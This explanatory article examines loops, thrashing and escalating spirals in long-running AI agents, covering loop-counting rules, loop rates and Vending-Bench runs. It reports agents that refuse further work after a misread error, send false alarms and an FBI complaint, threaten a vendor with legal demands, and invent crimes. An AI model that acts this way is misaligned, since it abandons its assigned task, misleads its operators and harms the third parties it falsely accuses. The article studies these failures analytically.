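# Repetitive fix loops and behavioral spirals in long-running AI agents

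## How a long-running agent works and how it gets stuck

Repetitive fix loops and behavioral spirals are failures of AI agents that work on a task for a long time. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that runs in a cycle, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Agents repair software, answer customers and manage simulated businesses, and some of these jobs take hours of real time or months of simulated time. During these jobs, an agent may retry a repair that has already failed, or switch back and forth between approaches without getting closer to a solution. It may also misinterpret a minor error and respond bizarrely. In all of these cases the agent keeps acting, but it has stopped making progress or its actions no longer fit the situation. Agents that destroy data while attempting a repair are a different problem.

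### The agent cycle

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are operations that other software carries out on request, such as running a command, reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the tool calls, manages the history and determines when the agent stops. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as a scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow.

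Suppose an online shop gives members 10 percent off, and a test of its checkout code fails. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a request to run the test.
2. The harness runs the test and gets an error: a $60.00 order came to $60.00, and the correct total is $54.00. This output is an observation, the term for whatever the environment returns after an action. The harness adds it to the text so far and calls the model again.
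3. The model asks for the checkout file, and the harness returns its contents. The code applies the discount only to customers whose status is "Member", with a capital letter. The customer in the test has the status "member".
4. The model requests an edit that makes the comparison ignore capital letters. The harness changes the file and returns a confirmation.
5. The model asks to run the test again, and this time the test passes.
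6. The model writes a short message to the developer and requests no tool. The harness delivers the message and the run ends.

Anthropic describes a similar repair in its documentation for developers who build agents on Claude, and the cycle there also ends when the model responds without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the same stopping rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under this rule, when the agent stops depends largely on the model's output. A harness can limit the number of turns or the spending, but within those limits the agent continues for as long as the model keeps calling tools.

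The model and the harness both shape what an agent does, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the two together. When an agent gets stuck, the model may have chosen a bad action, or the harness may have cut off the one line of the error message that mattered.

### What the model can see

Each time the harness calls the model, the model works from a single body of text called its context. The checkout agent's context includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request, every tool call and observation so far, and the model's own output. Developers measure the context in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and every model has a maximum, called the context window. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the largest Claude context windows hold a million tokens. The same page compares the window to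 working memory and distinguishes it from the text on which the company trained the model.

The checkout agent's general knowledge of programming comes from training, but information about this particular run, even about the previous step, reaches the model only through the context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which programs call Claude stores no conversation by default, so the harness must send the whole history with each request. In a beta option, the service keeps the history, but the model still has to read it. Developers may even add replies to the history that Claude never produced, and the model has no private memory to check them against. A failed edit in the context becomes part of the history the model continues from, but if the edit is missing, the model has no record that anyone tried it.

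The trajectory is the full record of a run, including all the reasoning, actions and observations. In a short run like the checkout repair, the trajectory and the context are nearly the same text. But in a long run, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls, and the history outgrows the context window. The harness then has to shorten the history in the context, which is called compression, or often compaction by companies.

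Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shortens its history by having the model summarize it. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Bolin writes that Codex replaces its history with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. A lighter method deletes only the raw results of old tool calls.

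All of these methods require guessing what the agent will need later. Suppose the checkout repair had been harder, and after forty steps the summary said "the discount test still fails" but didn't list the edits already tried. A model reading that summary could propose the first of those edits again, which would be reasonable given what it can see. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such choices about what to keep as irreversible and presents a partial remedy, in which the system stores the complete log outside the context and the harness can fetch parts of it back. Some agents also write notes to a file as they work. Logs and notes help only when something brings them back into the context, and the agent needs a reason to look for them.

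Even a complete trajectory can contain false statements by the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the reservation exists only if it is in the airline's database. An agent that never checks the database can keep working from a false premise for a long time, with every later step consistent with the earlier ones.

### Exact-repeat loops, thrashing and spirals

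The simplest way to get stuck is the exact-repeat loop, in which the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets back an observation it already had. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition. In the checkout example, suppose the model leaves out a space when it copies the line it wants to replace. The editing tool cannot find the miscopied text, so it returns "text not found" and leaves the file unchanged. The model then sends the identical edit again instead of reading the file, which would reveal the missing space. The same error comes back, and the model sends the edit a third time.

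A thrashing agent looks busier because it keeps changing its approach or rewriting the same code, but it gets no closer to a solution. Suppose the checkout agent adds a second discount in another part of the program. A test customer with the status "Member" now gets both discounts and pays $48.60. The agent removes both, and the total is $60.00 again. It rewrites the function that looks up customers, which crashes the program, and restores the old version. Then it adds the second discount once more, with different variable names. With each edit, the agent responds to the latest error and ignores what the earlier ones revealed. A search for exact repeats could miss most of this because the calls differ and several of the observations are new.

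Thrashing is also harder to recognize with confidence, because whether an agent is closer to a solution is a matter of judgment. A programmer who tries four wrong ideas and rules them out has made progress, even though the test still fails.

In a spiral, each response to a perceived problem is more extreme, or further from the task, than the last. Suppose the agent has completed the developer's task by fixing the discount, and the test passes, but the output includes a routine warning that a software library will drop an old function next year. The agent mistakes the warning for a sign of a damaged installation and reinstalls the library. The warning appears again, as it would on any working machine, and the agent writes that an intruder must have altered the library. It then drafts a security alert to the whole company, and finally declares the project unsafe and refuses to do any more work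 on it. The actions are all different, but each follows from the one before if one accepts the mistaken premise that the warning indicates damage.

One run can contain more than one of these patterns. For instance, a spiral may end in an exact-repeat loop if the agent keeps resending the same alert to an address that bounces.

Repeating a call is sometimes reasonable. An agent waiting for a slow server may check a job's status once a minute and receive "queued", then "running", then "finished". The call stays the same, but the answer changes and the agent acts on the change. Chen and colleagues' definition of a loop excludes repeated calls that return something new. A retry is sensible if it brings new information and the agent uses it. In an exact-repeat loop, the agent receives nothing new. A thrashing agent receives new information but makes little use of it, and an agent in a spiral interprets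 whatever it receives to fit the alarm it has already raised.

The definition can count appropriate waiting as repetition. If the server returns "running" five times in a row, the last four calls count as repeats, even though the agent was right to wait and learns from each one that the status still hasn't changed.

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail though nobody has changed the code, raise a similar difficulty, because getting the same result again is informative at first. Suppose an agent initially thinks a failure is equally likely to come from a real bug, which makes the test fail every time, or from flakiness, which makes it fail one time in five. Each failure divides the odds of flakiness by five. The probability that the test is flaky is about 17 percent after the first failure, about 4 percent after the second, and below 1 percent after the third. So one rerun is well worth doing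 and a second may be, but by the fifth the agent can predict the result and learns almost nothing from it.

### Why a program's infinite loop is a poor model

Programmers have long dealt with infinite loops. In the textbook case, a program is meant to repeat a block of instructions until some condition becomes true, but a mistake in the code prevents that from ever happening. Programmers fix the loop by finding and correcting the mistake.

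Some agents get stuck because their code sets no effective limit on the cycle. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs. In its worked example, a program keeps calling a model as long as the model's replies request a tool, and adds each web search to a growing history. A developer can repair that program by adding a limit. Hou and colleagues point out, however, that this loop differs from an ordinary one because the model's output and the tools' results partly keep it going. Their analysis excludes any lack of progress that inspecting the code cannot reveal.

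The checkout agent with the missing space belongs to that excluded group. The fault is in the model's sequence of choices, and its harness may contain no mistakes. The harness passes on the edit, returns the error and calls the model again, as its developers intended. The same code would have completed the repair if the model had read the file. Adding a limit would stop the run, but the test would still fail.

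A conventional program that returns to the same state with the same inputs will do the same thing again, so its loop never ends. A model usually selects its output with some randomness, so in a loop it is likely, but not certain, to repeat itself. Suppose that after each "text not found" the model sends the same edit again with probability 0.9. The run of identical edits then lasts ten calls on average, and about one run in eight continues past twenty. Two agents with the same model, harness and task could therefore have very different outcomes, and an agent could escape from a loop without any intervention.

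A constant 0.9 is too simple, though, because every failed call lengthens the context and so changes the model's input. The accumulated errors might make another repeat less likely, as they would for most people, or more likely. The structure of the cycle alone doesn't determine which effect occurs.

There are four questions to ask about any stuck agent. The first is what started the failure, which may be an ambiguous error message, a false assumption or a lost piece of history. The second is what sustains the failure after the first mistake, when the agent has many chances to choose differently. The third is why some agents escalate when many others repeat themselves harmlessly. The fourth is what ends the failure, whether a change in the model's own choices, a rule in the harness or a person who steps in. These questions can have different answers for the same failure. For example, a missing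 space can start a loop, but correcting the space doesn't help once the agent has moved on to rewriting the checkout system.

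## How loops are counted and how common they are

### A rule for exact repeats

A person can often spot a loop by reading the trajectory, but researchers who compare thousands of runs need a rule that software can apply. Chen and colleagues count a step as a repeat if the same tool call returned the same observation earlier in the run. The software ignores differences in spacing and argument order when it compares calls, but the observations must match character for character.

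In symbols, let aₜ be the tool call at step t, oₜ the observation and κ the normalization. The signature is xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), and each step gets a score:

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and sₜ = 0 otherwise.

A run loops if at least one of its steps scores 1, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

One example comes from an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an online server it hadn't visited yet and another for marking a server as visited. It searched from row 3, column 0, and got back "3,0", the position of a server. It did some other work without marking that server, then ran the same search twice more. Both searches returned "3,0" again because the server still counted as unvisited. The three searches score 0, 1 and 1. The agent marked the server later in the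 run.

The repeats in this example count even though they don't directly follow the original search. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an action only from its third execution in the same state, so three identical searches in one state would score 0, 0 and 1. The choice of rule affects any published loop rate, because a single accidental repeat is enough to classify a run as looping under Chen and colleagues' rule.

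### What exact matching catches and misses

The rule ignores whether a call succeeded, so it can find loops that produce no error message. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes two such runs at the company Funnel, which had randomly assigned its internal data agent's tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. With GLM-5.2, the agent sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one case, it kept running the query to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every call succeeded, so a monitor that counted errors would have reported nothing. If the preview was the same each time, Chen and colleagues' rule would give the first of the 254 calls a 0 and the other 253 a 1.

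Funnel's averages also show how extra calls can cancel out a model's speed advantage. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus 4.8, but it made 19 tool calls per task to Opus 4.8's 11, and its tasks took 14 percent longer. The agent's setup was also part of the problem. Some of its saved instructions named database tables that didn't exist, and some tools had ambiguous descriptions. Opus 4.8 worked around most of these faults.

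Exact matching misses a lot of repetition that a programmer would recognize at once. Suppose the checkout agent responds to "text not found" by resending the same miscopied line with a comment added to the replacement text. The step scores 0 because the arguments have changed, even though the edit fails for the same reason. An identical test command can also score 0 if the test program prints its running time, because "failed in 0.41 seconds" and "failed in 0.43 seconds" are different observations.

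Looser rules are meant to cover such cases. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a detector for stretches of similar actions, which may indicate repeated editing or checking without enough progress. *CARE-PO* (2026) counts a loop when a run ends with three or more near-duplicate calls. Such a loop often continues until the agent has used up its allowed calls and can no longer answer.

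Similar calls are an unreliable sign of a loop because ordinary work also contains many of them. For example, an agent that checks the squares of a grid one by one calls the same tool with slightly different arguments each time. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls in 75.7 percent of the runs of Qwen3-8B with its full history. Runs with near-duplicates had 0.68 times the odds of failure of runs without them, whereas runs with exact repeats had 1.62 times the odds of runs without those. A broader pattern, in which the agent switched from one set of arguments to another and straight back, was associated with 3.10 times the odds of failure but occurred in only 3.3 percent of runs.

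*EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, shows the same difficulty with newer models. Among failed runs that contained tool calls, 70.1 percent of GPT-5.5-R's and 28.6 percent of GPT-5.4's included two consecutive calls to the same tool with different arguments. Some of these calls may be retries, but according to the paper, others may fetch the next page of a list or look up a second person, so neither percentage is a loop rate.

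### Loop rates

Researchers noticed repetition well before they agreed on how to count it. In AgentBench, a 2024 set of agent tests, agents exceeded their task limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes step repetition.

Chen and colleagues measured loop rates mainly on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. They ran each model on 300 tasks and limited the Qwen3-8B agent to 30 turns per task. With its full history in the context, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs. The rates for the other models they tested with the full history were of a similar size:

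| Model | Loop rate on CodeGym, full history |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% |

All of these models could read every earlier call and its result, so a missing record cannot explain the repeats. Compression makes loops more common, and raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 57.3 percent.

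*TIDE* (2026) instead measures the loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that belong to loops. It treats a run as a path through the states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the path that leaves a state and comes back to it, or a single action that changes nothing. The first pass through a cycle isn't counted, because the agent may have explored a dead end and returned. Actions count as part of a loop only when they immediately repeat the same cycle.

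FrozenLake, one of the study's five test environments, is a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Suppose the agent steps left and back right, does the same again, and then reaches the goal in six more moves. The third and fourth moves repeat the cycle, so two of its ten actions belong to a loop, and the loop ratio is 20 percent. In the study's tests on FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 32.0 percent, so nearly a third of its moves repeated a cycle it had just completed.

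Larger models in the same family usually had lower ratios, but not always. From Qwen3-4B-Instruct to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the ratio fell from 15.8 to 1.0 percent on a block-stacking task and from 36.7 to 5.7 percent in a simulated online shop. *TIDE* calls this decline consistent, but its results include exceptions. On FrozenLake, the larger Qwen3 model looped more than the smaller one, at 37.7 percent, and Llama's ratio rose from 5.4 percent at 8 billion parameters to 9.5 percent at 70 billion. Chen and colleagues' table shows no steady decline with size for Qwen3 either.

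The strongest models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had loop ratios of at most 0.2 percent in all five environments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, looped in 21.3 percent of CodeGym runs. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different tasks and measured loops differently. One repeat among twenty actions makes the whole run count towards a loop rate, but it is only 5 percent of the actions. In Qwen3-8B's full-history runs on CodeGym, 29.0 percent of runs looped, but 6.6 percent of actions were exact repeats. A loop ratio also leaves out repeats with other work in between, like the second search on the server grid.

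Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is from *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). *CLASHarness* tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied conflicting information, and recorded how every run ended. No model had more than six runs that ended in an execution loop. This count may miss loops in runs that reached the step limit, since Lai and colleagues attribute some of those runs to search loops and repeated checking. But only six runs of GPT-6 Astra and three of Claude Opus 5 reached the limit, compared with 358 of DeepSeek V4 Flash and 535 of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

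So the best models rarely got permanently stuck on these tasks. The results don't show how often they repeated a call and then recovered, because such a run ends in some other way and isn't counted as stuck. The tasks were also short, with reference solutions of 7 to 18 steps, and repeats become more frequent as a run goes on. In Qwen3-8B's full-history runs, repeats rose from 2.3 percent of the first five actions to 13.9 percent of the sixteenth to twentieth.

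### Whether loops cause failure

Runs that loop fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six models, all with compressed histories. On average, 59.5 percent of the looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 percent of the loop-free runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap, failing in 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of its loop-free runs. Qwen3-8B, which fails most CodeGym tasks anyway, failed in 85 percent of its looping runs and 68 percent of its loop-free runs.

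Loops could do this damage because each repeat uses up one of the agent's limited turns without producing anything new. Looping runs of Qwen3-8B contained 6.5 repeats on average.

But hard tasks could produce the same gap even if loops were harmless. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It loops on 10 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones. Whether or not it loops, it fails 10 percent of the time on easy tasks and 70 percent of the time on hard ones. Then 43 of the 70 looping runs fail (61 percent), compared with 37 of the 130 loop-free runs (28 percent). That gap is wider than the average that Chen and colleagues measured.

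Failure can also lead to loops, because an agent that hasn't solved its task keeps acting after a successful one would have stopped, which gives it more chances to repeat itself. Comparing runs of similar length would remove some of this effect, and comparing several runs of the same task would remove much of the effect of difficulty. It would be better still to intervene on the loops and see whether success changes.

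One such intervention blocked any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. With compressed histories, it cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs in which a repeated call was executed from 57.3 to 5.7 percent, but task success barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.3 percent. This is evidence that executing the repeated calls did not itself make the agent fail. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the tendency to repeat, because the agent kept proposing repeats about as often as before and so still used turns on them.

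Training the model to avoid loops did change what it proposed. The success rate again barely changed for Qwen3-8B, at 25.9 percent, but rose by about seven percentage points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Plausibly, loops reduce success only when the model could otherwise have solved the task. But the training also made runs much shorter, so avoiding loops may not be the only reason for the gain.

A model that loops more than another can still solve more tasks. In *TIDE*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which writes out its thinking before it answers, had a loop ratio of 28.5 percent on the block-stacking task, compared with 15.8 percent for the ordinary version. It also solved 77 percent of the puzzles, compared with 40 percent, so its better reasoning more than made up for any harm from the loops.

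*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) changed an agent's observations while keeping the model the same. The agent had to solve a lockbox with four movable joints, finding out which joints blocked others by trying them, and it succeeded when it moved a particular joint. With a real robot and OpenAI's o1 model, the agent reached an 80 percent success rate after 11 steps using camera images, but needed 15 steps when given a perfect description of the joints. It misread the images fairly often, which suggested that perception errors might be helping.

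To test this, Zenkri and Brock ran 210 simulated trials with another model, GPT-4o. After each action, the software reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 60 percent across trials. The agent solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials when every report was true. Its success rate was about 2.85 times as high when the chance of a false report was 40 percent, but fell again at higher probabilities. Loops occurred in about 80 percent of trials without false reports, were least common at the 40 percent setting, and became more common above it. Across the simulated trials, the correlation between loop frequency and success was −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

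Their explanation is that a failed attempt leaves the lockbox unchanged, so the agent reads the same description again and has no new reason to try another joint, whereas a false report changes what it reads. This fits the idea that loops cause failure, but Zenkri and Brock rightly call it only a candidate mechanism. The noise may have helped in other ways, perhaps by making the agent try a wider range of joints. Success itself also reduces the loop count by shortening the trial. They define a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a trial, so an agent that opens the box in five steps has no room for a loop unless the two sequences overlap.

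For someone monitoring an agent, the causal question may matter less than how reliably a loop predicts failure, which depends heavily on the task. *Stop Going in Circles* found repeated steps in 64 of 100 map-reading tasks, and 61 of those failed. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it found them in 44 of 134 tasks, but the agent still completed 14 of those. The paper therefore treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help, rather than as a failed run.

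## How a misread delivery became a meltdown in vending-machine simulations

Counting repeated calls misses most spirals. The best-known examples come from a simulated vending-machine business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether agents could run the business for months, and published excerpts from several runs that went badly. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long-running work. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested in February 2025, but the excerpts still show, message by message, how a small mistake can grow.

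### A simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find wholesalers through a web search, order products by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about them. A formula determines daily sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather, the season and the day of the week. For physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine, the agent sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own tools.

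Each tool call moves simulated time forward, usually by 5 minutes to 5 hours. One tool skips to the next morning, when the agent learns what has sold and whether any email has arrived. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time.

The harness gives the model only the last 30,000 tokens of the history. To make up for this, the agent has three note-taking tools: a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries and a database it can search by meaning. Its score is its net worth at the end, including cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task do the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

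| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 80.3% |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 55.7% |

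Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with less than it started with. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, so a few very good runs account for the high average. In the best run, the agent tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that weekends were busier. It also wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

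One human run isn't enough to measure how much people vary. But the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they repeated the task, whereas Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt.

### The delivery-date trigger

Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models reacted to trouble in different ways, but the trouble usually started with the same mistake:

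1. The agent orders products and receives a confirmation email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the products are already in storage. In the simulation they may not arrive until later in the day.
3. The agent tells the sub-agent to restock the machine.
4. The sub-agent cannot find the products and reports an error.
5. The agent concludes that something has gone seriously wrong and starts trying to fix it.

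The first four steps do almost no harm. The error is as consistent with a delivery that is a few hours late as with a lost shipment or a broken system. The agent could easily tell these apart by checking the inventory again later or waiting for the simulation to send another email when the products are available. The failure begins when the agent assumes the alarming explanation without checking it.

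Backlund and Petersson do not report how many runs failed this way. Some of the weaker models had a more basic problem and couldn't even place an order.

The mistake didn't always lead to a dramatic response. In another short Sonnet run, the agent never understood how to stock the machine and blamed its poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other locations. Each of these actions looks like ordinary business planning on its own. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent also misunderstood its deliveries, and near the end of its run it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, though it still had about half of its starting money.

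### From a stocking error to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed too early that its orders had arrived, and the sub-agent's attempts to restock failed. The agent also thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, so it believed it had a deadline to resolve what was only a minor delay. The actual condition for failure was ten days of unpaid fees.

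By message 190, the agent was searching the web for emergency contacts at the company behind the machine. Three messages later, it wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. It justified this by claiming it had tried every other channel without a response. At message 245, it announced that the business would close, with less than 24 hours left before the failure it expected.

The closure existed only in the agent's emails, because the simulation had no tool for closing the business. The agent then noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee. At message 311 it reported the fee as an unauthorized charge against a terminated business, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". A complaint to the authorities would make some sense if the business had closed and someone was still taking money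 from its account, but the agent had based each step on the previous one without going back to the failed delivery.

The simulation produced replies only from wholesalers, so no executive or FBI officer could answer. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview, Petersson recalled that the agent's messages became more extreme when the FBI did not respond.

At message 390 the harness prompted the agent to continue its mission. The agent refused, saying the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. It promised to give the same answer to any further message, but its answers kept changing. In message 411 it imitated an entry in a federal crime database and warned that attempts to continue were potential crimes. It listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack, which add up to the original $500, so it was apparently counting every fee since the first day as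 theft, including those from before the supposed closure. In message 430 it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. By message 471 its reply was only a stage direction about silence, and its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

Backlund and Petersson call such breakdowns meltdowns. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a meltdown as a change from coherent but incorrect behavior to incoherent loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. By that definition, the email to the FBI was probably still coherent, because it followed from the agent's false beliefs. The crime-database message more likely marks the change, because in it the agent described $476 as under attack, although it had just declared all its assets surrendered.

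### Three other runs

Claude 3.5 Haiku escalated for much longer. Its agent believed that a vendor named Adrian Everett had taken its money and sent nothing. He had sent the products, but the agent had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. It wrote to him every day and threatened legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. (The two excerpts of the one-second email carry different message numbers, 1,081 and 1,460.)

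The one-second email demanded $30,926.50, including a $272.50 refund, $154 for fees and at least $30,500 for the destruction of the business. The agent calculated the fees correctly, at $2 for each of 77 days, even though the delivery failure had never happened. The email also complained about Everett's evasive response, which suggests that he had answered. Unanswered messages may have contributed to the meltdown in the Sonnet run, but Haiku's agent escalated while apparently getting replies.

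Later the agent ordered the sub-agent to carry out what it called "total nuclear legal intervention", including a small-claims filing and a press campaign. The sub-agent could only stock the machine, set prices, collect cash and read the machine's inventory. By message 1,781 the agent's demand had grown to $54,520.50.

In the worst o3-mini run, the agent made the same delivery mistake, searched for someone who could resolve the problem, and then stopped making valid tool calls. It kept writing that it was advancing to the next day with the appropriate tool, but it wrote this as ordinary text, so the harness had nothing to run. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit. The exact-repeat rule would count none of these messages because they contained no valid calls. *Beyond pass@1* proposes a detector that measures how unpredictable an agent's tool calls are within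 a moving window, but it too would have nothing to measure in a window without calls.

One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed and it could no longer continue. More than 700 messages later it was begging for something to do and questioning its own existence. It then began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story, and at message 1,002 this character reluctantly checked its inbox. At message 1,081 the agent noticed that an email it had already seen was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so the products might have arrived since that attempt. It told the sub-agent to try again. The restocking worked, and the machine made some sales.

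The information that ended this failure had been available for some time, but it helped only when the agent compared the email's date with the date of its own attempt. The Haiku agent never made such a comparison with its inventory. The desperate language evidently didn't prevent the later recovery, though one run can't show whether such language usually makes things worse.

Backlund and Petersson chose these excerpts because they were striking. The excerpts show how an agent could react to a misread delivery, but not how often it would react that way.

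### The reminder and the missing exit

When the model replies with text alone, the Vending-Bench harness sends the line "Continue on your mission by using your tools" and calls the model again, instead of ending the run as agent harnesses usually do.

Backlund and Petersson did not test the benchmark without this design, so its effect is a matter of interpretation. In the Sonnet run, it seems to have prolonged the breakdown rather than started it. The agent was still using tools when it searched for executives, announced the closure and wrote to the FBI, and the reminder first appears in the published excerpts after all of these. A harness with the ordinary stopping rule would have ended the run at the refusal in message 391, if not earlier, before the crime-database entry and the appeal to physics.

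The lack of any way to close the business probably mattered sooner. Petersson told Latent Space that the agent had decided to stop operating and keep its remaining money, a defensible choice for an owner who believes the business is about to fail. But the simulation kept charging the fee, and the agent took each charge as evidence of a crime. One of the hosts suggested that the repetition itself contributed to the meltdown, since the agent kept trying to quit and kept finding new charges. With a tool for closing the business, this run might have ended around message 245 without a meltdown, though still with no sales.

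Under the published rules, a run ends early only if the agent goes bankrupt. Time moves forward through tool calls, so an agent that refuses to use its tools incurs no new fees and never goes bankrupt. Backlund and Petersson do not explain why the Sonnet run stopped at message 1,076, when the agent apparently still had most of its money.

The reminder gives the agent no new information about the delivery or the fee. Each exchange adds another refusal to the context, and over hundreds of exchanges the refusals push out older messages. This could make the next refusal more likely, but testing that requires controlled experiments on what the context contains.

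However, the same reminder kept the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent running long enough to recover. An ordinary harness would have ended that run at message 245, with the products unsold. The reminder to use tools is also unlikely to explain the Haiku agent's escalation, because that agent was still emailing its vendor and instructing its sub-agent late in the run.

Financial pressure might also have contributed. Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of the daily fee using GPT-4o mini. When they raised the fee to $5, every run ended before day 100. When they removed it, sales did not improve, and the agent appeared to get stuck waiting day after day. So at least this model could fail without a recurring charge. However, GPT-4o mini's runs varied a lot, and none of the published meltdowns came from it.

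### Whether a full context was the cause

Backlund and Petersson reject an obvious explanation, that the agents failed because the history of a long run had filled their contexts. In the abstract they conclude that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", and later they claim, more cautiously, that growing input cannot be the only cause.

Vending-Bench's main evidence compares the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token window filled, for each of nine models. If full windows caused the failures, one might expect models whose windows filled later to keep selling for longer, but the correlation between the two averages was only 0.167.

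Nine averages are weak evidence, and the result depends on one of them. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its window did not fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's data may also come from fewer runs than the rest. Its mean and lowest net worth are both $273.70, and its mean and lowest sales are both 118 units. These matches would be unlikely across five runs, but a single run would produce them.

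The higher correlation doesn't show that full windows cause failure either. An agent that does more each day takes fewer simulated days both to fill its window and to use up its 2,000 messages. The two dates could be correlated just because some agents work faster than others.

Agents could evidently fail before their context windows filled, as would be expected if they misunderstood their first delivery. Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, but its window filled on day 32. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, so a full window did not stop it immediately.

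That delay is also consistent with a different memory problem. Once the window is full, the oldest messages start to disappear, and they may include a supplier's account number or what the agent learned from its first delivery. The agent might not need this information again for weeks, so losing it could cause a failure long after the window filled. The correlation doesn't rule this out.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the context window. With GPT-4o mini, agents with 60,000 tokens did worse than those with 30,000, and agents with 10,000 did better. This suggests that room for more history would not have prevented the failures. Taken at face value, it also suggests that a longer context can hurt performance. But the test covered only one model with five runs per setting, and at the standard setting the agent increased its net worth in just two of the five runs.

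By June 2026, Backlund described the lesson differently. He told Latent Space that very full context windows had more or less crashed the models, and that AI companies weren't yet training for long contexts when he and Petersson built the benchmark. His account is a recollection without new data, and it conflicts with the paper's abstract. The early failures show that an agent can misread a delivery without a full context. It is still unclear whether a long context made the later escalation more likely.

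### Newer models and Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has replaced the original benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which still starts the agent with $500 and charges $2 a day. A run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Deliveries can be late, so the agent still can't safely rely on expected delivery dates. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions explain that goods appear in the inventory when they arrive.

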